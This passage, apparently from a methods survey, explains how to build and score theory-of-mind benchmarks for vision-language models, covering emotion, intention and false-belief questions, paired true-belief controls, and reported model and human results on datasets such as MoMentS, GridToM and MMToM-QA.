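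A program that renders a scene stores the position of every object, so a question writer can work out what a character could have seen. *MMToM-QA* (2024) has 134 videos of a person searching for everyday objects at home and 600 two-option questions, half about goals and half about beliefs, according to *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025). In *MoMentS*, Villa-Cueva, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) object that such videos contain no meaningful social interaction or emotional complexity. In *SoMi-ToM*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address the lack of social interaction with a simulated environment in which several agents interact. Even there, a simulator can only establish that a cup was in view, and a real person might not have noticed it.

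Test builders who use illustrations can specify exactly the scene a question needs. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini models to write 591 short stories and draw 844 pictures for them. In one scene, a child asks his grandfather for the big apple, but leaves hide the biggest one from the grandfather, so he picks the medium one. A photograph of such a scene could take a long time to find. The story determines what each character can see and wants, but only if the picture matches it, and the team had to revise about 567 of the pictures by hand.

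### MoMentS: people write and a model checks

Villa-Cueva and colleagues built MoMentS from 168 short films of about 10 to 20 minutes each. The benchmark has 2,335 four-option questions covering the seven ATOMS categories. A film shows what led up to a scene and often what happened afterwards, so question writers have much better evidence of what a character was thinking than they would from a single photograph.

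The team first had crowdworkers write 268 questions and all their answer options. Four models given only the questions and options, with no film or transcript, answered 55–61% of the questions correctly. The researchers then rewrote some distractors themselves, but models could still pick the right answers. People evidently find it hard to write wrong answers that a language model can't rule out.

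For the final version, 16 annotators each specialized in two or three categories and watched each film to the end before writing about it. They alternated between a week of writing questions and a week of writing distractors for each other's questions. As they worked, a language model (first GPT-4o-mini, later GPT-4o) tried to answer each new item six times without the film, with the options reordered each time. If it was right at least five times, the platform flagged the distractors as too easy.

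This lowered the four models' scores without context to 35–40%, still above chance. The flagging threshold helps to explain why they didn't fall further. If the six attempts were independent, pure guessing would trigger the flag in only about 1 case in 200, so false alarms are rare. But an item that the model guesses correctly 60% of the time would trigger it in only 23% of cases. The check therefore misses many moderate giveaways, though it catches blatant ones. A lower threshold or more attempts would catch more of them but would require more rewriting.

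MoMentS is harder than CulturalToM-VQA for both models and people. On 100 random questions, three people scored 85–87% individually, and their majority answer was right on 91. The best model Villa-Cueva and colleagues tested, LLaVA-Video-72B, reached 67.7%. Park and colleagues later ran newer models on a 325-question subset, where GPT-4o scored 70.7%, Gemini 3.0 Flash 64.8% and GPT-5.2 63.0%. GPT-4o did best even though it had been used to help remove questions it could guess.

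Some of the nine questions that the human majority missed may have a wrong or debatable answer key rather than being difficult, since only one annotator wrote each question and its correct answer. The benchmark's coverage is also limited because 144 of the 168 films are in English and most reflect Western norms. The annotators all came from Canada and Mexico.

### When a model writes the test

When a model writes the questions, it can produce one of every kind for every image, which gives even coverage that human writers rarely achieve. It also keeps to the assigned category. Chen, Jiang and colleagues found only one story in the wrong category when they reviewed Gemini's texts, while crowdworkers in the MoMentS pilot often mislabeled the ability they were testing.

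The main danger is that the writer's mistakes end up in the answer key. Suppose GPT-4.1 mistakes a polite smile for happiness. The description then records happiness, the question builds on it, and a model that reads the smile correctly is marked wrong. Reviewers can catch such errors, but they are likely to accept a plausible answer shown next to an ambiguous photograph. It is safer to have reviewers answer the question before they see the key. CulturalToM-VQA did something close to this in its human baseline, which covered 481 of its 5,095 questions.

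Errors about culture are the hardest to catch. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset reflects the limits of GPT-4.1's cultural knowledge, and that language models tend to have Western biases in social reasoning. Their raters agreed on cultural appropriateness for 99.8% of the sampled questions. But two raters who don't know a custom well can miss the same mistake, and a 40-hour course on many cultures can't replace growing up in one. A benchmark about culture needs at least one reviewer from each culture it covers.

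A model may also be unable to solve the kind of question it is writing. Chen, Jiang and colleagues chose Gemini 3.0 Pro because it did best on the original psychological tasks. It got 29 of 31 correct on the tasks that needed only text, but 5 of 8 on those that needed a picture. That second score is too low to trust the model to set the answers to new picture tasks, so the review by three human experts is essential. The team also had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the models' free-text answers, including those of another Gemini model. They justify this by saying that it agreed closely with human graders, but a judge from a different company would have removed the doubt about bias toward a related model.

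Models trained on similar text may phrase things in similar ways, so a model taking the test could recognize the typical wording of a correct answer. Al Nazi and colleagues list this as a limitation. Shuffling the options doesn't help because it leaves their wording unchanged. A check like the one in MoMentS can catch such patterns whether a person or a model wrote the distractors. Preferably, several models from different companies should do the guessing.

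Paying people to write questions costs less than one might expect, which weakens the cost argument for using models instead. The main annotation round of MoMentS cost $8,745, or about $3.75 per question, even though the annotators had to watch whole films. At that rate, 5,095 questions would cost about $19,000.

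## Writing questions about emotions, desires and intentions

The easiest question to write about a photograph of a person is what they are feeling. Psychologists have asked children and adults this question in several ways, but the versions that are easiest to turn into image questions are the least likely to test theory of mind.

### How psychologists test emotion understanding

The Theory of Mind Task Battery, a set of illustrated stories for young children, includes questions about emotions and desires. Nader-Grosbois, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of the Theory of Mind Task Battery (French Version)*, gave it to 649 typically developing children and 155 children with intellectual disabilities. An examiner reads each story aloud, and the child chooses among four answers and can point to a picture instead of speaking. In the first four questions, the child identifies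 joy, anger, fear and sadness in faces. In a later question, the child works out what a character feels from what the character wants. Harder questions cover feelings that depend on beliefs, or what one character thinks another feels.

Four of the six possible points in the battery's score for "affective" theory of mind come from recognizing expressions. Beaudoin and colleagues' definition would exclude all four. An earlier study of 209 Belgian children gives some support to their view. Factor analysis, which groups questions that the same children tend to get right, found separate groups for emotion recognition, perspective-taking and complex inference. This suggests that a child can be good at reading faces without being equally good at working out a feeling from a belief.

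The emotion category in ATOMS also covers unusual reactions, different people's feelings about the same event, mixed feelings, hidden feelings and guilt. Researchers have tested some of these much more often than others. Beaudoin and colleagues found tests of hidden feelings in 107 of the 830 studies they reviewed, but tests of mixed feelings in only 16.

| Test | Can one photograph carry it? | What the answer requires |
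|---|---|---|
| Naming an expression | Yes | Recognizing a visible cue |
| Reading the Mind in the Eyes | Yes | Matching a word to the eye region of a face |
| Feeling caused by an event | Yes, if the event is visible | Knowing how people usually react |
| Feeling caused by a desire | Partly: the picture shows what the person got, and the text gives their wish | Comparing the outcome with the wish |
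| Mixed feelings | Partly: the text usually has to explain why the person is torn | Keeping two reactions in mind |
| Hidden feeling | Partly: the picture shows the display, and the text gives the reason for hiding the feeling | Setting the display aside |

### Reading the Mind in the Eyes

In 2001, Baron-Cohen, who co-designed the Sally-Anne experiment, and his colleagues published Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a harder test for adults. Participants look at 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes and, for each one, choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The test needs almost no adaptation for vision-language models because it already consists of multiple-choice questions about images.

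OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, does better on this test than most people. Akben, Gude and Ajjan (2025), in *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts*, ran the model 100 times and compared the results with existing data from 17,680 people. It averaged 90%, compared with 71% for people. On a newer version with faces of several races, it scored 83% and people scored 62%.

GPT-4o may have seen the original test in training, since the test is more than twenty years old and widely cited. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues, 2024) therefore also used the multiracial version, which first appeared online after the model's training data cutoff. GPT-4o still outperformed the human participants but, unlike them, was more accurate on white faces than on others.

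Turning the original photographs upside down reduced human accuracy by about 15% and GPT-4o's by more than 50%. On the multiracial version, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped below the chance score of 25%. This shows that GPT-4o was using the pictures, because turning them over would not affect a model that chose from the words alone. It also shows that the model's skill depends on seeing faces the usual way up. Its errors were consistent, such as mistaking upside-down threatening faces for scared ones, which people rarely did.

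Groups of people did better than groups of GPT-4o runs when Akben and colleagues took the most common answer in each group. Voting removes errors only if the voters make different ones, and GPT-4o tends to repeat the same error. People may also have an advantage because of how the test was made. The original faces came from magazines, so the correct word is based on someone's judgment of the face rather than a record of what the person felt. If the answer key depends on human agreement, a large group of people should come close to reproducing it.

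Psychologists disagree about what the test measures. *Assessing the integration of social information using AI-generated videos* notes recent criticism that it may mainly measure emotion recognition, not theory of mind. *Reading the Eyes in VR* (2026) cites the counterargument that the test is sensitive to differences between clinical and non-clinical groups. That sensitivity is a good reason to use the test in a clinic but a weaker reason to use it on a model, because a test can separate two groups of people without showing which ability a model used to answer it.

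### What a face shows and what a person feels

People often show feelings they don't have or hide the ones they do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes*, distinguish four ways. A person can show a feeling more weakly than they feel it, exaggerate it, replace it with another, or display one when they feel nothing. In one of their videos, a customer tells a shoe-shop employee that he is going to steal the shoes. The employee feels surprised and anxious but stays friendly and offers him a different size. Someone who saw only a photograph of that moment could easily mistake it for a pleasant sale.

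The TRACE-Bench benchmark has 3,746 questions on 646 videos. In a separate check, models described clips in which a character displayed one emotion but felt another. OpenAI's GPT-5 identified the felt emotion in 50% of 58 such moments, and Qwen3-VL in 40% of 55. Giving the models a prior analysis of what the events meant to each character raised these figures to 60% and 51%. With this help, Qwen3-VL almost stopped mistaking the displayed emotion for the felt one, but it often named a third emotion instead. An item about a hidden feeling therefore needs both the displayed emotion and a third emotion as distractors.

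Benchmarks also need scenes where characters show what they really feel. When Li and colleagues asked whether a character was altering their emotional display, the models they examined wrongly answered yes in 76–96% of cases where the character was not. A test made up only of hidden feelings would reward this bias toward answering yes.

### Does the rest of the scene help?

People often argue that a benchmark should show whole scenes because we don't judge faces in isolation. *Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a boy who looks surprised when the picture is cropped to his body, but seems happy and excited in the full picture, which shows him blowing out birthday candles. The EMOTIC dataset has 23,571 images with 34,320 labeled people. More than a quarter of these people have a partly hidden or very blurry face,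 so an observer has to use other cues.

Kosti and colleagues trained one neural network on people's bodies and another on their bodies plus the whole image. They scored each network out of 100 on how well it picked out the people with a given emotion label. With the same training method, adding the whole image raised the average score from 22.4 to 27.4 and the score for sadness from 6.2 to 19.7. The networks are old and weak by current standards, but the comparison shows that the surroundings contain information about how people label emotions.

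More than half the photographs in CulturalToM-VQA come from *FindingEmo* (Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators judged each scene of several people as a whole. The labels suit a question about the mood of a gathering, but they don't record what any one person feels. Mertens and colleagues found the photographs by searching the web for combinations of an emotion, a group and a setting, such as "amused seniors circus". Such searches probably favor pictures in which the emotion is obvious.

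Context makes an emotion easier to guess, but a model can make that guess without theory of mind. Kosti and colleagues found that people on ski slopes were often labeled with anticipation or excitement, while labels of sadness and annoyance were more common in workplaces than in sports scenes. A model can learn these associations and apply them to anybody on a ski slope, including someone who is terrified of skiing. As with the mourners at the cemetery, the question has to give the person a reason to feel something other than what the scene suggests.

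### Who decides which answer is correct?

In a scripted story, the writer can state what a character wants and knows, and the correct answer follows from that without anyone having to interpret the character's face. In one children's task that Beaudoin and colleagues describe, a character sees a can of her favorite drink but doesn't know that somebody has replaced the contents with a drink she dislikes. She is happy because she believes the can contains her favorite drink.

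For a found photograph, the answer is usually an agreed reading by people who never met the person in it. EMOTIC's annotators labeled what they thought people were feeling, and Kosti and colleagues accordingly call the result the apparent emotion. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

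A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. EMOTIC averaged about 0.3. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), which used artificial faces and 40 emotion categories, reports an average of 0.20 between pairs of human annotators. Part of this disagreement is over word choice, since one person may choose "happiness" where another also ticks "pleasure" and "affection". Even so, these figures are too low to use a single annotator's label as a reliable answer key. FindingEmo has only one annotation per image, so its public labels don't show which photographs people would disagree about.

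Agreement is much higher in CulturalToM-VQA's human baseline, probably because of its answer options. People who hesitate between happiness, pleasure and affection will all choose happiness if it is the only pleasant option.

The simplest improvement is to ask what the person appears to feel, which observers can settle. A test builder can also collect several independent readings of each photograph before writing the options and discard photographs on which people disagree. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the subtle cases, and it doesn't show that the question requires theory of mind.

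### Rewriting "What is she feeling?"

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a café smiling at her friend. Behind her, where she can't see him, a waiter is approaching with a slice of chocolate cake. The standard question would ask what she is feeling, with "happy" as the answer. A model only has to detect the smile to get this right. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* found a positivity bias in Gemini models, and a model with that bias might choose "happy" even without detecting the smile.

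The same photograph can support better questions if the text adds that Dana ordered the lemon tart and dislikes every other dessert on the menu.

| What the question needs | Question | Correct answer | Most useful distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her expression | What is Dana feeling? | Happy | None of the usual wrong emotions is very informative |
| Her desire | The waiter is bringing Dana's dessert. How will she feel when she sees it? | Disappointed, because she wanted something else | Pleased, because people enjoy cake |
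| Her knowledge | How does Dana feel about her dessert right now? | She is looking forward to it, because she expects the tart | Disappointed, because it is the wrong dessert |

The distractor for the desire question is the typical reaction to cake, which ignores what Dana wants. The distractor for the knowledge question is an egocentric error, because it treats Dana as having information about the cake that only the model has. Another option could describe her as pleased that the tart has arrived, to detect a model that mistook the cake for the tart. A separate control question should ask what the waiter is carrying.

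A model might still guess the answer to the desire question from the text, because a story that mentions someone's dislikes usually leads to disappointment. Adding a second photograph in which the waiter is carrying the lemon tart solves this. The wording and options stay the same, but Dana will now be pleased. If a model gets credit only for answering both versions correctly, random guessing succeeds one time in 16, or about 6%.

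This check is worthwhile because words can override visual evidence. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) tested models on videos in which the words pointed to the wrong emotion. Three vision-language models judged 61–69% of these clips correctly with the sound off, but they often switched to a wrong answer when they also received a transcript. In the main comparison, no model got more than 33% of these clips right.

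The rewritten questions also have drawbacks. The test builder needs staged or generated pictures, because suitable pairs of photographs are hard to find. And a question that originally tested only emotion now also depends on a desire or a belief.

### Questions about desires

A photograph can show good evidence of what somebody wants, such as an outstretched hand or a gaze fixed on another person's plate. But many desires are predictable without such evidence. In one EMOTIC picture, a boy with an apple looks annoyed while another child has chocolate. According to the annotation, he longs for the chocolate. A model could reach the same answer without using his expression, because most children would prefer chocolate.

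Children's tests deal with this by using a desire that differs from the child's own. A model has no snack preference to set aside, but it has learned what people usually like, so a good item should go against that pattern. For example, the picture could show the boy reaching past the chocolate for the apple. "He wants the chocolate" is then a useful distractor, because a model that relied on the usual preference would choose it.

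Questions about desires and emotions are often easy when a story states everything in words. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on a subset of CoMMET, their benchmark of illustrated stories. The stories in this subset had complete text, and the model saw them without the pictures. A story counted as solved only if the model got all its questions right. It solved 100% of the emotion stories and 93% of the desire stories, but only 52% of those about intentions. Among stories that combined two mental states, it solved 98% of those about beliefs and emotions but only 5% of those about beliefs and desires. A builder therefore can't assume that combining states makes a question difficult, and should test each combination.

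### Questions about intentions

*Vision Language Models See What You Want but Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces IntentBench, a set of 100 single-image questions about what people are trying to do. Most of the questions are based on ambiguous everyday situations, and others use cartoon scenes of the kind developmental psychologists use. The team tested 37 models and 22 college students. All the models scored above chance (about 25%), larger models tended to do better, and GPT-4o came close to human accuracy. The same models did much worse on PerspectBench, the team's companion test of perspective-taking.

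The researchers rewrote any question that fewer than 80% of participants answered correctly, then gave it to new people. Participants could also skip questions they found unclear, and the human baseline counted only those who answered. These are sensible ways to remove bad questions, but they guarantee a high human score, so comparing models with people needs some care. With only 100 questions, small gaps between a model and people are also weak evidence of a real difference.

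Gao and colleagues themselves suggest that a model may infer intentions by associating actions with their surroundings, without considering anyone's point of view. For example, a model can predict from the objects alone that a person holding a knife over a chopping board is probably going to cut vegetables. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that similar everyday pictures may be common in training data.

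In *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025) used open-ended questions to learn more about the basis for the models' answers. They chose 30 images, mostly from stock-photo sites, with clear cues such as gaze, posture or the use of an object. A single prompt asked each model to state what the people intended or felt, identify the visual cues that supported its answer, and predict what would happen next. They compared the answers with human annotations and gave one point for a correct answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

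| Model | Intention or feeling (of 30) | Visual cues (of 30) | What happens next (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA, 7 billion parameters | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

The two GPT models differ by half a point on intentions, which is one partly correct answer, so the difference does not show which is better. All four models failed to recognize that someone was trying to cheat in an exam, and described the person as "focused" or "multitasking". A cheater has a reason to look like everyone else in the room, so the intention is hidden, as a feeling can be. DeepSeek described a scene of bullying as amusing and mistook a police interrogation for a hospital visit.

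Smaller models sometimes identified the right intention while relying on incorrect visual details, and a multiple-choice question would have given them full credit. The totals in the table don't show these cases either, because a model could earn its intention points on some images and its cue points on others. Asking which cue supports the answer helps only if the benchmark scores both answers together for each image. Even then, a correct cue doesn't prove that the model used it, because the model could have found the justification after choosing its answer.

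In some children's tests, the same action can be deliberate or accidental, depending on what the person knew. Using this design for image questions could make intentions harder to guess from familiar scenes. For example, a photograph could show a man leaving a café with a black umbrella while another black umbrella, with his name on the handle, is still in the stand. A model that relies on the familiar scene would answer that he is taking his own umbrella home, and one that notices only the name might answer that he is stealing. If the text says that he came in with one umbrella and doesn't want to take anyone else's, the best explanation is that he took the wrong one by mistake. A second version could keep the same picture but say that he noticed his name on the umbrella in the stand before choosing the other one, which would change the correct answer.

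## Writing false-belief questions for a still image

The man who takes the wrong umbrella has a false belief, but the photograph can't show this without help from the text. Most false-belief questions have the same problem, because people usually hold a false belief after missing a change, and one photograph can't show the scene both before and after the change. The question writer can supply the missing moment in several ways, and the choice affects what the question tests.

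The table adapts the Sally-Anne story in five ways. The question is always "Where will Sally look for her marble?" and the correct answer is the basket.

| Form | What the model sees | What the text adds |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the present | Sally coming through the door, and the marble in Anne's box, where the viewer can see it but Sally can't | Sally left her marble in the basket. Anne moved it while Sally was out. |
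| Picture of the past | Sally in the room, with the marble in the basket | Sally leaves. Then Anne moves the marble to the box. |
| Series of pictures | Sally putting the marble in the basket; Anne alone, moving it to the box; Sally coming back | Nothing |
| Video | The whole story | Nothing, or details that the camera misses |
| Blocked line of sight | Anne putting the marble in the box behind Sally's back | Sally left her marble in the basket a moment ago. |

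### A picture of the present

CulturalToM-VQA uses the first form. The model has to set aside what it can see and infer the character's mistaken belief from the text. Al Nazi and colleagues say this is why false belief was the hardest of their six tasks. The ten models scored from 19% to 83% on it. The four strongest models scored 82–99% across all the tasks, so they were probably near the top of the false-belief range.

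The lowest score in the range is below the 25% expected by chance. As with the low overall scores, the cause could be unusable answers or a consistent egocentric error. Counting how often each model chose an option that matched the picture instead of the belief would help distinguish the two.

The task's definition may add to the difficulty. In their appendix, Al Nazi and colleagues write that the text can supply a character's true intent while the picture shows behavior that doesn't match it. That would cover a guest who smiles at a present he plans to return, even though he has no false belief himself and only the viewer may be misled.

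Another, less obvious weakness of this form is that a model can answer correctly without looking at the picture. In the Sally-Anne version, the correct answer is the basket, which the text has to mention because that is where Sally left the marble. The picture adds only a plausible wrong answer. It is useful to know whether the picture misleads a model, but a model that ignores images would pass this test too.

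### A picture of the past

*Recreating False-Belief Tests as Visual Question Answering Tasks* (Erdemann, 2023) used the second form for its CLEVR-ToM dataset. Each computer-generated picture shows blocks, balls, cylinders and a chess pawn in a hat that plays the part of Sally. The text then describes two events. In one item, the pawn leaves, and then a small blue cylinder turns green. The question is what color the pawn thinks the cylinder is at the end, and the answer is blue, as in the picture. In other items, an object disappears or two objects swap places.

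Here the egocentric error is to update the picture with everything in the text. A model that ignores the text and describes the picture will get every false-belief item right. The same model would get every item wrong if the picture showed the present, so false-belief scores from the two forms are not comparable.

An early version of CLEVR-ToM often gave away the answer in the text. If the text said that the pawn saw the cylinder turn green, the answer had to be green. If an object became metal and the only other material was rubber, a pawn that missed the change had to think it was rubber. Erdemann therefore added items in which one object changes and the question is about another. After that, a network that received only the text scored 57.3% overall, though it still answered 78.4% of the questions about size and material correctly.

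A network that also received the picture scored 97.6% and did about equally well whether or not the pawn had left before the change. It had trained on 70% of the dataset's two million questions, which came from the same templates as the test questions. It learned the rule for these scenes, but its score is weak evidence of how it would handle other kinds of scene.

Twenty adults scored only 76.1% on an earlier version, although all passed the ordinary Sally-Anne test. They were about as accurate on false beliefs as on true ones, so the beliefs probably didn't confuse them. Some had taken "behind" to mean behind from the pawn's point of view, while the answer key used the viewer's. A pilot with people can reveal this kind of ambiguity, but training a network won't, because the network learns whatever convention the answer key follows.

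### Several pictures or a video

A series of pictures can show the change itself. Erdemann describes a 2016 dataset by Eysenbach and colleagues in which each story had eight abstract scenes. The task was to identify who was mistaken and when, but not what that person believed. A Sally-Anne series needs at least three pictures, and the middle one must show that Sally is away. The model must also recognize the same people and objects from one picture to the next, so a wrong answer may just mean that it confused Sally with Anne.

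*MMToM-QA* combines videos of someone searching a home with a written description of the rooms, since the camera doesn't show everything. In its false-belief items, the person is wrong about what a container holds, but not because they missed a change. In a typical item, a woman who may be looking for a cupcake is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain one. The question is whether she thinks there is a cupcake inside, and the more likely answer is yes, because she is about to look there. In the true-belief items, the cabinet does contain the object. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 94% of the true-belief items right but only 13% of the false-belief items, while people got about 96% of both. *MMToM-QA* attributes GPT-4V's errors to confusing what was in the containers, which it identified correctly, with what the person believed was in them.

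These two types of item don't make a good pair, because the correct answer to both is always that the person thinks the object is there. A model could get all 200 right by always choosing that answer. It would fail the other 100 belief questions, which are about containers the person passed without checking, and would score 67% overall.

Newer models have almost solved this part of the benchmark. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the 300 belief questions correctly. Even if all six errors were on false-belief items, it got 94% of those items right. But it scored only 49.7% on the questions about people's goals, no better than guessing between two options.

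Many models receive only a few frames of a video, so a video benchmark often becomes a series of pictures. MMToM-QA used videos averaging 1,462 frames and gave the multimodal models a few frames from each, taken at regular intervals. In a Sally-Anne video, such a sample could easily miss the moment when Anne moves the marble. It is safer to choose the frames by hand, or at least to check that they include every event the answer depends on.

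### A blocked line of sight

The fifth form needs only one picture. The text states where Sally left the marble, and the picture shows Anne moving it to the box while Sally has her back turned. If Sally is facing Anne instead, the correct answer changes to the box, although the text stays the same. The model has to work out from the picture whether Sally saw the change, whereas in the two forms with a written history the text states this. That makes the fifth form the best one for testing whether a model can infer a belief from an image.

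A false-belief item has to give Sally a reason to believe something definite, such as having put the marble in the basket herself. Blocking her view is not enough. If she had never known where the marble was, she would not know where to look, and the question would test knowledge instead of belief. The question should also specify the moment shown in the picture, because Sally could turn around a second later.

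CulturalToM-VQA also uses lines of sight, but for its perspective coordination task. Test writers would usually have to stage or generate a pair of images that differ only in which way Sally faces, as with the pictures of Dana's dessert.

### Adding a true-belief twin

Every false-belief item, whatever its form, needs a twin in which Sally sees the change. The scene, the question and the options stay the same, but the correct answer is now that she will look in the box. The table shows why the twin matters, assuming that half the items are false-belief versions and half are their true-belief twins.

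| How the model answers | False-belief items right | True-belief items right | Average | Pairs fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the real location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the first location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses between these two locations | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Guesses among four options | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| Follows what Sally saw | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

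The second model would get a perfect score on a benchmark with only false-belief items. Mixing in the twins lowers its average to 50%, but the first model and a guesser would also average 50%. Paired scoring, as in the dessert example, gives neither fixed habit any credit.

If a model answers a share *t* of the true-belief items and a share *f* of the false-belief items correctly, the share of pairs in which it gets both items right is at least *t* + *f* − 1 and at most the smaller of *t* and *f*. A model with an average accuracy of 75% could therefore get both items right in as few as half the pairs.

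*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* introduced GridToM, a benchmark with this kind of scoring. It has 1,296 stories, or 648 pairs, about two characters who move between three rooms on a grid. In the false-belief version, a closed door keeps the main character from perceiving what happens on the other side, while in the true-belief version the door is open. Each model received seven frames and a written description, and chose between two answers.

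| | True belief | False belief | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4% | 43.8% | 13.4% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 53.2% | 42.8% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but got almost every true-belief question wrong. GridToM suggests that such models rely too heavily on patterns from false-belief tasks and overlook details like the open door. Misreading the frames can't be the main explanation, because GPT-4o got only 14.2% of the pairs right when it was given the text descriptions without the frames. The text-only version of Doubao got every pair right from the same descriptions, so they contained enough information.

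LLaVA-Next-Video hardly ever changed its answer when the door was open instead of closed. It got exactly one answer right in 94% of the pairs and both right in 0.8%. Its accuracies on the two versions (53.2% and 42.8%) look like guessing, but a model that guessed independently with those accuracies would get both answers right in about 23% of the pairs (0.532 × 0.428).

In MMToM-QA, GPT-4V reported the facts when the question was about a belief, which is the opposite of GPT-4o's mistake in GridToM. On false-belief items alone, GPT-4V scores 13% and GPT-4o scores 100%, but neither score shows that the model can track who knows what. Al Nazi and colleagues don't describe any matching true-belief questions for CulturalToM-VQA, so a model that habitually names the outdated state of affairs could do very well on its false-belief questions.

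### Small changes to familiar stories

Tomer Ullman had already found this weakness in text tasks. His 2023 paper *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* responded to Michal Kosinski's argument that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. Ullman took stories that GPT-3.5 could solve and changed a detail. In one version, the container was transparent, so the character could see what was inside. In another, the question was about the character who had moved the object. GPT-3.5 tended to answer as if nothing had changed. Both changes make the belief in question true, so they work much like true-belief twins.

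The published 2024 version of Kosinski's study used stricter scoring. Each task combined a false-belief story with three true-belief versions and reversed copies of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. GPT-4 solved about 75% of the tasks, which Al Nazi and colleagues compare to the level of six-year-olds. This is good evidence against the claim that models only repeat the standard solution, at least for GPT-4 and these stories. The tasks don't cover every possible alteration, though, and GPT-4o's later results on GridToM show that a model can still fall back on the standard solution in a new setting.

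Failing an altered story doesn't prove that a model has no understanding of beliefs. The model may have failed to infer that Sally can see the marble through a transparent container. A test builder can check this by also asking whether Sally can see into the container.

The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested open models at different stages of training on 192 short stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. Some stories ended with a phrase like "David thinks the wine is in the", and others with David looking for the wine. The researchers checked which of the two locations the model assigned a higher probability as the next word.

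The verb "thinks" made OLMo 2 13B, the best of these models, more likely to choose the first location even when the character had seen the move. Late in the first stage of training, the model suddenly got worse at true-belief stories with "thinks" and better at false-belief stories without it. That would fit a growing general tendency to choose the first location. Later training improved its results on false-belief stories without "thinks", but the effect of the verb remained.

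The team also tried one of Ullman's alterations, asking about the character who had moved the object. When the sentence contained "thinks", OLMo 2 13B favored the object's old location, even though this character had just taken it from there. A Sally-Anne benchmark should therefore include some questions about Anne, and use both "Where will she look?" and "Where does she think it is?" in both twins. Otherwise a model can learn to give the outdated location whenever a question asks what someone thinks.

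Ullman's kind of alteration works well in pictures. In the picture of the present, the builder can replace Anne's box with a glass one that Sally can see into from the door. The text still says that Anne moved the marble while Sally was out, but Sally will now go to the box. A model that answers from the familiar story alone will choose the basket.

### Memory and reality questions

The Sally-Anne experiment has two control questions, a memory question (where was the marble at first?) and a reality question (where is it now?). Most image benchmarks omit both, though text benchmarks have used them for years. Erdemann notes that in 2018 Nematzadeh and colleagues added questions about the original and actual state of the scene.

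In an image benchmark, these questions can also show which part of the input caused a problem. When the picture shows the present, answering the reality question requires the picture and answering the memory question requires the text; when it shows the past, this is reversed. A model that gets only the reality question wrong when the picture shows the present has probably misread the picture.

Liao and colleagues used reality questions in a text experiment with sets of four matched stories. In each set, a character sees an object in one place, and the object then moves to one of two other places, with or without the character seeing it. The character's belief should change to the new location only if the character sees the move. GPT-4o answered only 57% of the belief questions correctly and got all four right in just 6% of the sets. Because it answered all the reality questions correctly,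 its errors were about the character's belief rather than the object's location.

The team's own system, which also runs on GPT-4o, keeps a separate record of what each character could have seen or heard. It got 98.5% of the belief questions and 96% of the complete sets right. Without these records, the system was wrong in 78 of the 100 stories with an unseen move, and all 78 wrong answers named the object's real location. We can call these errors egocentric with some confidence because the system had answered all the reality questions correctly.

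Rivière and colleagues also asked where the object was at the start and end of the story. OLMo 2 13B generally learned to answer these questions earlier in training than the belief questions, and answered them more accurately. But it couldn't reliably identify who had put the object in its first location, even though it tracked that character's beliefs best. Understanding the story requires telling the two characters apart, so "Who put the marble in the basket?" is a useful third control question.

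Models usually get each question separately, so a correct answer to the reality question shows that the model can read the picture, but not that it did so when it answered the belief question. Putting all the questions in one prompt would avoid this problem, but might draw the model's attention to the difference between the two locations. Separate prompts are the better default for comparing models, and a builder can run a sample in both formats to see whether the format changes the results.

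A scene has six questions if each twin has a belief, a memory and a reality question. Requiring all six to be right makes it very unlikely that a model passes by guessing, but it also means that one small slip fails the whole scene. A model that gets each question right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all six right in only 74% of scenes (0.95⁶). A builder should therefore report the paired belief score for all scenes, the same score for scenes in which the model passed the control questions, and the number of scenes in that second group.

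## Writing perspective-taking questions

Perspective-taking questions test only whether a model can work out what someone can see. A model has to do this before it can say, for example, what Sally believes after Anne moves the marble behind her back. These questions suit still images better than other theory-of-mind questions do, because the picture can contain everything the answer depends on.

### Seeing and knowing

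Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing what another person can see, and level 2 is knowing how it looks from where they are. Children can manage level 1 from about age two, but much older children still struggle with level 2.

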